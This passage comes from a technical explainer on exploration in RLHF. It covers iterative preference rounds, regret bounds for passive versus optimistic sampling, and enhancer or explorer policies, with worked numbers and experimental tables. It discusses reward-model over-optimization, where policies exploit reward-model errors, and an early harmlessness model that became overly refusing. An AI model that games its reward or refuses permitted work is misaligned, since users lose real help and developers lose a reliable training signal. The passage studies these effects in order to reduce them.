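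The third batch contained better responses, based on the final reward model's scores, but they were also harder to judge. The model predicted the annotators' choices correctly 74% of the time on the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. As policies improve, their responses become closer in quality, and annotators have to make finer distinctions.

Annotators preferred the models from the weekly rounds to those from the fixed dataset, but the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, which could explain the preference. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test of helpfulness. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Everything else was equal, and annotators clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The new rounds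 had therefore made the data better as well as more plentiful, even though the policies that wrote the responses had been through RLHF.

The trained models showed one measurable sign of the loss of variety, or entropy, that had worried Anthropic. They were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered term. Anthropic did not run the same rounds with a single snapshot instead of several, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from that of better policies.

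The harmlessness data show what happens when comparisons miss the best responses. Anthropic asked annotators to provoke the model and then pick the *more harmful* of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like, such as an explanation of why the request is harmful. The policy could score well by refusing, and an early version became very hard to provoke but not very helpful. The labeling instructions caused this, not pessimism. But as the theorem would predict for any process that keeps missing a class of good responses, more labels of the same kind would not have filled the gap.

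### Does over-optimization fade over the rounds?

Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels in their four simulated rounds, which gave them a stand-in for the true reward that Anthropic had no way of knowing. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, they could plot its score from this model alongside its score from the small reward model in training. Over-optimization shows up as a gap between the two curves. The policy had 410 million parameters and the smaller reward models 70 million, and most results average eight runs.

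The gap narrowed with each round. In the first round, the true score dropped sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence with every tested method of combining the comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy. Pooling all the comparisons helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. Training only on the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was less effective but still far better than stopping after one round.

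However, over-optimization persisted. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a small gap remained after the fourth whatever the design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, which reveal errors that averages hide. The distributions differed again at high KL divergence in every round. A policy that moves beyond the responses in its comparisons still finds errors, and each round only extends how far it can move before it does.

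One would expect the curve to flatten if each round's comparisons were less informative than the last, if a reward model with 70 million parameters were running out of capacity, or if the policy were approaching the best score available to a model of its size. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Their pessimistic variant, which gives each response the lowest score from any round's reward model, comes closest to a direct test. Because the first round's model stays in the set, a response's reward can never rise above that model's score for it. If the first model underrated a good kind of response, no number of later comparisons can correct the mistake. By contrast, new comparisons reduce a penalty based on Γ. The policy kept improving even under the lowest-score rule, but it is still unclear whether pessimism slowed the improvement.

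Neither Anthropic nor Wolf and colleagues isolated pessimism as a cause of slower progress. Anthropic trained its policies on the plain score, with no uncertainty penalty. Wolf and colleagues changed the reward rule but did not test an optimistic variant. A clean test would vary only the multiplier c, from negative to positive, and keep the starting model, the KL coefficient and the number of labels fixed. It would measure after each round how uncertain the reward model remains about the responses a better policy would give.

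## Is the policy's own randomness enough exploration?

A language model picks its responses at random, so passive sampling occasionally produces unusual ones without a bonus or second policy. Xie and colleagues constructed a problem in which passive sampling needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β to find a better response, where β is the KL coefficient. Wu and colleagues later proved that the regret of passive sampling, its total shortfall, is proportional to log T, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only a fixed amount. Both results are correct, and they differ mostly because of β. In both, the learner retrains after every comparison, so T counts both comparisons and rounds.

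### A better response that passive sampling misses

The problem has one prompt and two responses, an ordinary one with reward 1/2 and a better one with reward 1.

1. The reference policy gives the better response with a tiny probability, ε = exp(−1/(8β)). At β = 0.02 that is about once in 520 responses.
2. The learner may choose between only two policies: the reference policy and the best policy under the KL penalty. At β = 0.02 the best policy gives the better response practically every time.
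3. In each round the current policy writes two responses, an annotator compares them, and the learner refits with DPO on all the comparisons so far.
4. The learner starts from the reference policy, so both responses are the ordinary one with probability at least 1 − 2ε. A comparison of a response with itself adds log 2 to the loss whichever policy the learner considers. The fit is a tie, and the learner keeps the reference policy.
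5. The next round starts exactly where the last one did.

The chance that this continues for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%. While it continues, the policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/8. At β = 0.02 the shortfall is 0.37, because the best policy has a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.125, while the reference policy has a reward of about 0.5 and no penalty.

The number of rounds, 1/(2ε), equals ½·exp(1/(8β)), which is 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, which Xie and colleagues used in their own training runs, it is less than two, so the result is trivial at that value.

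These numbers understate the problem because the 1/8 in the exponent is only a convenient choice. Always giving a response that the reference policy gives with probability ε incurs a KL penalty of β·log(1/ε), so it is worthwhile whenever the gain in reward exceeds that penalty. If the gain is 1/2, the learner would still lose about 0.1 per round by missing the response even with ε as small as exp(−0.4/β). At β = 0.02, the better response would then turn up about once in 485 million samples, and the same argument gives a wait of about 240 million comparisons.

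In step 4, the learner could break the tie in favor of the better policy only by luck, because the data don't favor either one. A random choice between two policies would be right half the time, but a language model has a vast number of untested responses, so a random choice among them is much less likely to find a better one.

### A proof that passive sampling is efficient

Wu and colleagues' algorithm also has no bonus and no uncertainty penalty. Each round collects a single comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, whereas in an ordinary labeling round the current policy writes both. The next policy is the exact KL-penalized solution for the refitted reward.

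Drawing the second response from the reference policy guarantees a minimum amount of exploration. In the earlier three-response example, a few unlucky verdicts at β = 0.02 pushed the probability of response C below one in a trillion. If the reference policy writes half of all the responses, C still turns up in about 5% of pairs, and the mistake gets corrected. Xie and colleagues similarly note that their own optimistic algorithm can fail when β is small if both responses come from the current policy, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. The drawback of using the reference policy, as with any weak opponent, is that the verdicts become predictable once the current policy has improved.

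The proof rests on a simple lemma. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The trained policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of such numerators over the reference policy's responses, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

for every response and every possible reward function. No policy that could turn out to be the best one gives any response more than exp(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, so comparisons drawn from the reference policy carry at least some information about every candidate. Without a KL penalty there is no such limit, because the best policy simply gives its favorite response every time.

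The logarithm then follows in three steps. First, the shortfall of a policy π equals β·KL(π ‖ π*), which near the best policy grows with the square of the reward error, so small errors cause very little shortfall. Take β = 1 and two equally good responses that the reference policy gives equally often. If the reward model wrongly scores one of them 0.2 higher, the policy gives it 55% of the time and the shortfall is 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the shortfall to about 0.00125. Second, by the lemma, the squared error on the responses that matter is at most exp(2/β) times the squared error on the responses actually compared. Third, the squared error on the compared responses falls roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T.

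Put together, the bound in the proof is

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·d·log(NT/δ).

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new pair can still be surprising given all the earlier ones. In the linear model, d is roughly the number of features.

The lemma also applies to the fixed datasets of the previous section. If a dataset covers what the reference policy writes, it covers every candidate policy to within the same factor. Under that condition, Wu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate, without pessimism, has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The bound that Xiong and colleagues prove for a pessimistic policy shrinks only as 1/√n.

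Wu and colleagues simulated prompts made of five random numbers, with six fixed responses and β = 1. They compared passive sampling with optimistic rewards at bonus weights of 0.3 and 0.5, averaging over five runs. The regret curves had nearly the same shape, though regret was slightly higher for passive sampling as comparisons accumulated. Passive sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. But with only six responses and penalties this strong, every response is easy to find, so the simulations don't test the situation Xie and colleagues constructed.

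### What hides in the constant

The logarithmic bound describes how regret grows with T for a fixed β. The penalty for passive sampling is a factor of exp(1/β) in the main text of Wu and colleagues and exp(2/β) in their full proof. The table lists both factors next to the number of rounds in the lower bound.

| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) | Rounds in the lower bound, ½·exp(1/(8β)) |
|---|---|---|---|
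| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | under 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,000 | under 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 259 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ | 134,000 |

At β = 1 the factor matters little. At β = 0.02, the upper end of the range that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT, it is 5 × 10²¹. A policy of this form can lose at most 2 points per comparison, so its regret never exceeds 2T. The logarithmic bound improves on that only when T is far beyond any labeling budget, including the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta added for Llama 2.

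The two theorems are therefore consistent. In the two-response problem at β = 0.02, a learner that misses the better response for 259 rounds loses about 97 points in total, far below the upper bound.

Wu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the dependence on β is fundamental or a product of their proof. The two-response problem partly answers this. It fits their assumptions if the learner has two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that rates both responses equally. As long as the fit returns the second function, the current policy is the reference policy, so their algorithm draws the same uninformative pairs. Passive sampling therefore cannot avoid some factor exponential in 1/β, although the exponent could be smaller than 2/β.

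The lemma also limits how much there is to learn at β = 1. Suppose the reference policy gives one excellent response 1% of the time, with reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives the excellent response only 2.7% of the time and improves the penalized objective by 0.007 over the reference policy. Passive sampling does well at β = 1 largely because the best policy is so close to the reference policy.

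Optimism avoids the exponential factor, at least in simpler problems. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward instead of a comparison. The paper's optimistic algorithm has regret of about (K/β)·log²T, ignoring smaller factors, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better than order (K/β)·log T. Both bounds grow linearly with 1/β, which is 50 at β = 0.02. These rates hold once T exceeds roughly K/β². With fewer rounds, the KL penalty is too weak to help, and regret grows like √(KT), as it does without a penalty.

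K is so large for a language model that the more relevant results replace it with the eluder dimension d. The bound for an optimistic learner then contains a factor of d/β. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a bound for passive sampling that replaces this factor with about (1/β)·exp(2/β), which doesn't depend on d, and they extend the result to comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, passive sampling therefore has the better guarantee only when exp(2/β) is less than d. If d is one million, the two guarantees are about equal at β = 0.14. At β = 0.1, d would have to be close to 500 million to favor passive sampling. These are upper bounds, and either method may do much better than its bound.

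### If only the top-ranked response counts

Low regret under the KL penalty is hard to achieve because a policy has to get the probability of every response right. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses an easier measure called temperature-zero regret. After each comparison, it measures how much worse the fitted reward model's top-ranked response is than the truly best response. The name refers to sampling at temperature zero, which always picks the top choice. The pairs for labeling still come from the randomized policy.

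Kang proves that this regret, summed over all rounds, stays below a fixed number however long training goes on. The key assumption is that for every prompt, the best response's reward exceeds all others by at least some fixed margin. If the margin is 0.3, the reward model can be off by anything less than 0.15 on every response and still rank the right one first. The chance of an error large enough to change the top response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so these chances add up to a finite total over all rounds. Once the errors are too small to change the top response, the policy's probabilities may still be slightly wrong, but its top choice stays the same.

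Kang tested this on the same kind of six-response problem, with β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and 50 runs of 200 comparisons each. Regret per round was close to zero well before the hundredth comparison.

However, the fixed number again depends exponentially on 1/β. If B is the largest absolute value of a reward after centering, the proof's bound grows as exp(8B/β) for pairwise comparisons. With B = 1/2, that factor is 55 at β = 1 and about 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.02, and a bound as large as the second is no use for a real project.

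The margin also has to hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one. The flat reward in the two-response problem violates this condition. For the simulation, Kang generated random problems until he found one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which was the forty-seventh. He points out that even this problem doesn't satisfy the full condition, since the learner could still fit a reward that rates all responses equally. A uniform margin seems unlikely for open-ended writing, where many answers are about equally good.

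In practice, a policy may also be unable to produce the response that the reward model ranks first. The reward model might correctly score an unusual proof above all the familiar ones, but if the policy writes such a proof once in a billion attempts, no user will see it. Temperature-zero regret counts this case as a success. This metric fits best when developers generate many candidates and use the reward model to pick among them, because then only the ranking of the candidates matters.

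### What the proofs take for granted

Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kang all assume that the true reward function is among the candidates (realizability). If it isn't, more data will not reduce the error to zero, and a constant error per round makes regret grow in proportion to T. The assumption matters less for the lower bound, because it holds in that two-candidate problem. Passive sampling still fails there, so a richer reward model would not help.

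They also assume that the reference policy gives the best response with some positive probability. In theory, this is nearly always true for a language model, since every token has a positive probability, but the best response may be so unlikely that it is never sampled. With truncated sampling, the assumption can fail completely. Under Asghari and colleagues' limit of five candidates per token, any response containing a token outside those five has probability zero.

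The third assumption is exact optimization. After every comparison, the learner finds the best-fitting reward function in the whole class and then adopts the exact KL-penalized policy. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on thousands of comparisons at a time. It could do worse, because the policy may stop far short of the solution that the bounds describe. It could also do better by accident, because training a neural network on tested responses also changes its probabilities for untested ones. The learner in the two-response problem instead returns to exactly the same policy every time.

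### When theory favors deliberate exploration

Two calculations from above combine into a rule of thumb. If both responses come from the reference policy, a response with probability ε turns up after about 1/(2ε) comparisons. Moving the policy toward it pays off fully only if the gain in reward exceeds β·log(1/ε). So after n comparisons, a response that is worth adopting can remain unseen only if

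β < gain / log(2n).

For a gain of 1, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold for β is 0.13 after a thousand comparisons and 0.067 after 1.4 million. For a gain of 1/2, both thresholds are halved. Passive sampling is enough at β = 1 and probably enough for a large labeling project at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 or 0.02, it may miss excellent responses throughout the project.

Two things make the real threshold higher than the rule suggests. First, the n in the formula counts only comparisons from which the reward model can learn about that kind of response. A project with a million comparisons may have only a few hundred about legal drafting, for example. Second, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards range over 5 points instead of 1, the lemma's factor becomes exp(5/β), so β = 0.1 behaves like β = 0.02. Comparing two projects' KL coefficients therefore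 tells us little unless we know how each project scales its rewards.

The rule identifies when a valuable response could stay hidden, but such a response may not exist. If the supervised fine-tuned model already writes every kind of good answer reasonably often, and one response in each pair keeps coming from that model, passive sampling will find those answers at any β. A small β also doesn't guarantee that optimism will work, since Li and Yan's lower bounds show that some optimistic algorithms get stuck too. The case for deliberate exploration is strongest when the KL penalty is weak relative to the rewards, the reference policy rarely gives the best kind of answer, and enough labeling rounds remain to use what the exploration finds.

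## How does pairing an exploiting agent with an exploring agent work?

A comparison needs two responses, but they can come from different policies. Developers will release only one of these policies, so the other doesn't have to be good as long as its responses make the comparisons informative. Xiong and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm for repeated labeling rounds. Their main agent, the policy that developers would release, exploits the current reward estimate. Their enhancer writes the response that annotators compare with the main agent's, to help improve the next reward model. The design comes from research on games, such as *The Power of Exploiter* (2021), which trains a learner alongside a second agent that looks for its weaknesses.

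If the enhancer writes a bad response, an annotator reads it rather than a user. The argument is weaker for a company that collects comparisons from its own customers, who see both responses. Xiong and colleagues also analyze an average regret that counts the shortfall of both agents, which fits that case better.

### One round of the algorithm

The enhancer needs a width for whole policies. Let φ(x, π) be the average features of a policy's responses to a prompt x. The width Γ(π₁, π₂) between two policies is the average over prompts of the earlier formula, sqrt(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), with z = φ(x, π₂) − φ(x, π₁). Each round then has four steps.

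1. Developers fit the reward estimate r̂ to all comparisons so far.
2. The main agent π₁ maximizes E[r̂] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref), with no bonus and no uncertainty penalty.
3. The enhancer π₂ maximizes Γ(π₁, π₂) among the policies that satisfy β · KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) ≤ c · Γ(π₁, π₂).
4. Each agent writes one response per prompt, and annotators compare them.

After the last round, developers pick the best of all the main agents on a validation set.

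The limit in step 3 trades off distance from the main agent against the information gained. Without it, the enhancer could write gibberish, which no comparison has covered. Some policy always satisfies the limit, because the main agent has a distance and width of zero.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and all estimated rewards are equal, so the main agent is the reference policy. An enhancer that always writes C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.0 from the main agent, which becomes 0.60 when multiplied by β = 0.2. Its width is 1.32, which becomes 0.66 when multiplied by c = 0.5. Since 0.60 is less than 0.66, the policy is within the limit, and no other policy has a larger width.

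In a round of 100 pairs, about 95 then compare C with A or B. The width of C relative to A falls from 1.41 to 0.11, compared with 0.32 after the average round of passive sampling and 0.15 with the optimistic policy. The main agent still gives C only 5% of the time.

After that round, an enhancer that always wrote C would still incur a penalty of 0.60, but its width would contribute only 0.05. If the estimated rewards are still equal, an enhancer that changes only the frequency of C can now raise it to about 8%. The enhancer moves back toward the main agent as the data come in.

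### Why the limit doesn't exclude the best policy

A limit on exploration is risky if it can rule out the policy we are looking for. Xiong and colleagues prove that this one doesn't, with high probability. Because π₁ is the exact solution for r̂, its true shortfall against the best policy π* is

J(π*) − J(π₁) = E_π*[r* − r̂] − E_π₁[r* − r̂] − β · KL(π* ‖ π₁).

The left side can't be negative, so β · KL(π* ‖ π₁) is at most the difference between the two reward errors. If c is large enough, that difference is at most c · Γ(π₁, π*), so π* satisfies the condition in step 3.

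The same equation limits the shortfall. Dropping the KL term gives

J(π*) − J(π₁) ≤ c · Γ(π₁, π*) ≤ c · Γ(π₁, π₂).

The last step holds because the enhancer has the largest width of all the allowed policies, and π* is one of them. The algorithm can calculate the right-hand side without knowing π*. The annotators then compare responses from the main agent and the enhancer, which adds to Σ in the direction where the width was large. With d features, the width can stay large in only a limited number of directions, so it must eventually be small, and the main agent of that round is close to the best policy.

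The argument also explains why the enhancer avoids failing on the two-response problem that Xie and colleagues designed to make passive sampling fail. In that problem, a smaller β makes the better response exponentially rarer under passive sampling, but an enhancer that always writes it incurs the same 1/8 penalty at every β. If the untested response is about as uncertain as C was, the enhancer tries it in the first round.

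### How many comparisons the guarantee needs

Let ε be the shortfall we are willing to accept, let B be an upper limit on the length of the weight vector θ, and let γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), which is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward gap of B. Xiong and colleagues prove that if each round collects about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons and the number of rounds T satisfies T ≥ d · log T, at least one round's main agent is within ε of the best policy. The total is about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

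With 10 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons, or 930,000 in total. With 1,000 features, it gives about 9,100 rounds and 24 billion comparisons. Raising B from 1 to 4 multiplies either comparison total by 124. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these figures only give a rough idea of scale, but real projects run far fewer rounds.

The bound is useful mainly because it has no factor of exp(1/β), doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, and doesn't require a starting dataset with good coverage. But it assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that developers can solve for both agents exactly. It also guarantees only that one of the main agents is good, so developers have to use the validation set to find it.

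### When the reference policy can be the enhancer

Solving step 3 is the hard part, and a project with a good starting dataset can skip it. Xiong and colleagues show that the reference policy can then write every opposing response. The shortfall of the main agent in some round is at most about

sqrt(d/(γ²m)) + c · Γ(π_ref, π*),

where m is the number of comparisons per round, and Γ now uses the old and new comparisons together. The second term resembles the bound for a fixed dataset, so one might ask why anyone would collect more. As the main agent improves, comparing it with the reference policy becomes more and more like comparing π* with the reference policy, which is the difference that Γ measures here.

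Their coverage assumption requires the old dataset to be about as large as all the new data, as it was for Llama 2. Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the same pairing without an old dataset, and its regret bound contains a factor exponential in 1/β. Good initial coverage removes that factor here.

### Stand-ins for the enhancer

A neural network has no formula for Γ, so nobody runs step 3 as written on a language model. Xiong and colleagues take from it the looser principle that the second policy should differ from the main agent as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence moderate. They list three common ways to do this.

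The first is best-of-n sampling, where the enhancer's response is the highest-scoring of n responses from the main agent. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of this policy from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of the main agent's responses, best-of-n sampling produces it n·u^(n−1) times as often as a single sample does. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the best-of-n responses gives the bound.

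The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.6 for n = 100, so even a large n keeps the enhancer fairly close. The actual divergence can be much smaller when the policy often gives the same response. If the policy gives its top-scoring response 90% of the time, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

The other two are different checkpoints, as in Anthropic's project, and different sampling temperatures, as in Llama 2. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so the main agent could be the model after one pass over the data, and the enhancer could be the model after two. The temperature controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ), so a low temperature favors the most likely choices.

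All three limit the distance from the main agent, but none calculates a width. The table shows how much the missing width matters in the three-response example. It gives the enhancer's probability of writing C when C's estimated reward is slightly above or below those of A and B, with the temperature applied to whole responses.

| Enhancer | C's estimate slightly higher | C's estimate slightly lower |
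|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the width | 100% | 100% |
| Best of 8 | 34% | 4 in 100 billion |
| Another checkpoint | 5% | 5% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 2% | 2% |

Best-of-n picks the sampled response with the highest estimated reward. It therefore favors C if C's uncertain estimate happens to be high, and otherwise produces C even less often than the main agent does. It also can't produce any response more than n times as often as the main agent, so best-of-8 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most eight in a million.

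Pairing the main agent with an earlier checkpoint adds nothing here, because the main agent is the reference policy and every checkpoint is the same. In a real run, an earlier checkpoint is usually closer to the reference policy than the main agent is, so using it as the enhancer resembles using the reference policy. A higher temperature makes rare responses more common, regardless of whether annotators have judged them a thousand times or never seen them.

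*RLHF Workflow* combines two of these methods. It samples half the candidates at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and compares the best of 8 with the worst of 8. In the example at temperature 1.0, this selection puts C into 34% of the pairs if its estimate is slightly the highest or slightly the lowest, but into fewer than 2% if it falls between the other two. The selection therefore favors responses with extreme scores. The resulting pairs have a large estimated reward gap, so a reward model tends to learn little from their labels. In *RLHF Workflow*, the reward model that ranks the responses also labels the pairs, so the new pairs can't correct it, although they can still be used to train the policy.

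Asghari and colleagues do without an enhancer and pick the pair on which their reward model is most uncertain from a single policy's samples.

### What the experiments measured

Xiong and colleagues tested the version that uses the reference policy as the enhancer. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model and took prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, stood in for the annotators, and they call its score the gold reward. Every method got 77,000 comparisons and used β = 0.1.

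Offline DPO trained on all 77,000 comparisons at once, and the starting model wrote both responses in each. The hybrid method began with 25,000 of these comparisons. Two further rounds added 52,000 new comparisons in total, each between a response from the current policy and one from the starting model. Each round retrained the policy from the starting model on all the data so far.

| Method | New comparisons after the first round | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts |
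|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | none | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid, three rounds | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 compared the hybrid with offline DPO on 100 prompts, preferring the hybrid on 42 and DPO on 13, with 45 ties. The DPO baseline was strong because it was the best checkpoint as measured by gold reward. The hybrid's answers were only slightly longer than DPO's (263 versus 241), so length probably explains little of the gap.

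The reference policy wrote the hybrid's second response, so no part of the method looked for uncertain responses, and the gain measures the value of fresh data. Fresh labels add only modest value here. Multi-step RSO fits a reward model to the original 77,000 comparisons, then uses it to choose and label new responses from the improving policy, in three steps with a shrinking KL coefficient. It gains 0.44 points without any new gold-reward labels, compared with the hybrid's 0.52. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore seems to come from training on responses closer to those of a good policy, whether the gold reward or a learned reward model labels them.

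A larger run used best-of-8 as the enhancer. It started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran three rounds of about 20,000 comparisons, with UltraRM again supplying the preferences. The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The win rate rose with each round, and by the second it had passed both offline DPO and RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses.

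The final win rate was 30.5%, but 24.2% after the benchmark's correction for length, which offsets the judge's preference for long answers. Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM favors long responses too. *RLHF Workflow* later measured an average correlation of 0.19 between UltraRM's scores and response length, against 0.06 for its own reward model. Best-of-n amplifies this bias because it selects responses that the scoring model overrates. Xiong and colleagues reached a length-corrected 34.8% in another run, but that run is weak evidence about the enhancer because it also used a stronger reward model and better prompts.

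An experiment in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) isolates best-of-n better. Its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

- 22.5% for offline DPO
- 33.2% for online DPO, with new responses from the current policy
- 34.1% for online DPO with best-of-5 as the enhancer
- 35.5% for online DPO with a bonus for rarely seen responses

Moving from offline to online training added almost 11 points to the win rate, and best-of-5 added about 1 more. On 805 prompts, a win rate near a third has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points if each prompt counts as a simple win or loss, so the gain from best-of-5 could easily be noise.

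### Preferences without a reward

The algorithm so far assumes that each response has a reward, which rules out circular preferences. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. It fits a preference model P̂, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. Because responses no longer have individual scores, the paper defines the best policy through a game between two policies. Each policy is scored on how well it does in comparisons against the other, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference policy. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat in this game.

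The main agent plays the equilibrium of the game under P̂. The enhancer maximizes a more general width, the largest value over all candidate preference models P of

|P − P̂| on the new pair of policies / sqrt(λ + sum of (P − P̂)² over past pairs).

The ratio is large if some preference model agrees with P̂ on the old comparisons but disagrees on the new ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the ratio is at most 1 + e^B times the earlier width.

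The guarantee resembles the previous one. After about twice as many rounds as the eluder coefficient (a close relative of the eluder dimension), there is a main agent that no rival beats by more than ε under the penalized score. The total number of comparisons again grows as the square of this coefficient divided by ε². The basic algorithm puts no distance limit on the enhancer. Ye and colleagues add one for practical use, because an unrestricted search is difficult and doesn't guarantee that the enhancer itself is good.

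They leave all the exploration to the enhancer so that the main agent can use existing training methods unchanged. In two other designs, the main agent does the exploring itself. Li and Yan's algorithm compares the current policy with the previous one and builds optimism into the reward estimate that trains both. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also draws the second response from the previous policy and adds a bonus to the reward.

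In practice, Ye and colleagues use best-of-4 as the enhancer, choosing the best response with a knockout tournament. They describe the matches as decided by the true preference signal, so human annotators would have to make three more comparisons per prompt. In their experiment, a language model served as the annotator, with 60,000 training prompts over three rounds. The online method reached 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4% for its offline counterpart and 4.6% for the starting model. They did not run the online method without best-of-4, so the result again doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from that of the enhancer.

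### A cautious main policy and an adversarial explorer

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (June 2026), Nan, Li and colleagues study the same game with INPO, a simpler method that fits no preference model. In each round, INPO moves the policy toward responses that beat the previous policy while pulling it back toward the reference policy. They prove that INPO can fail as passive sampling does. In their worst case, with 90% probability, the policy stays far from the equilibrium as long as the batch size times the number of rounds is below about 6,700 at β = 0.02, or 1.8 billion at β = 0.01.

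Their algorithm, ENPO, has an updated main policy and an explorer, which plays the role of the enhancer. A round works as follows.

1. An earlier main policy and the explorer each write one response per pair, and the pairs join the dataset.
2. Annotators compare every response in the dataset with fresh responses from the latest main policy, which gives an estimated win rate for each.
3. The main policy takes a step toward responses with high win rates. An extra loss term raises the probability of its own recent responses and so keeps the step small.
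4. The algorithm searches for the next explorer.

Nan and colleagues call step 3 pessimistic, but in a different sense from a lower confidence bound. The extra term only anchors the new policy to the last one and contains no uncertainty width. The optimistic versions of DPO use a similar term with the opposite sign.

In step 4, let π_t be the new main policy and π any alternative, and write g = log(π_t/π) for how much they disagree about a response. The explorer is the policy π̃ that, for the most favorable choice of π, maximizes

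(average g under the last main policy − average g under π̃)² / (λ + sum of squared differences in g over past pairs).

This ratio is the squared width again, with policies in place of reward models. The numerator measures disagreement on new responses, and the denominator measures how much of that disagreement the past comparisons would already have revealed. In a game, the main policy must do well against any opponent, so the explorer looks for opponents that the past data barely cover.

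Nan and colleagues prove that the summed distance from equilibrium over T rounds grows at most as √T/β², ignoring constants, logarithms and a complexity measure. At β = 0.02, 1/β² is 2,500, whereas the exponential in their lower bound for INPO is 268,000. But each round needs more comparisons than the last. Round t needs about t³, because step 2 re-estimates every old response against the new policy, so a hundred rounds would take about 26 million. Halving the average distance takes four times as many rounds and roughly 256 times as many comparisons.

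A second algorithm improves √T to log T. It fits a preference model, then searches all possible responses for the one whose comparison with the main policy's response is most uncertain. This search is infeasible for a language model.

For real training, Nan and colleagues simplify the explorer until it is cheap. Their simplified objective rewards responses that the last update made more likely, with a penalty b for distance from the previous policy. Its exact solution is

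π̃ ∝ π_(t−1) · (π_t/π_(t−1))^(1/b).

With b = 1, the explorer is the new main policy. With b = 0.5, a response that the last update made twice as likely becomes about four times as likely under the explorer, so the explorer moves further than the main policy in the same direction. This version no longer includes the denominator with the past comparisons or any measure of uncertainty.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, used a reward model to supply the preferences, and averaged three runs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4o mini judged both. DENPO is the practical version of ENPO, and XPO is the optimistic method of Xie and colleagues.

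| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO | default | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| DENPO | default | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| INPO | 8 times larger | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 8 times larger | 58.3% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, the explorer made no visible difference. DENPO outperformed INPO because it kept improving at step sizes that badly degraded INPO. DENPO uses about twice as much GPU time per round, but in a single run with nearly equal GPU time, INPO's best checkpoint over six rounds reached only 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 57.9% for DENPO.

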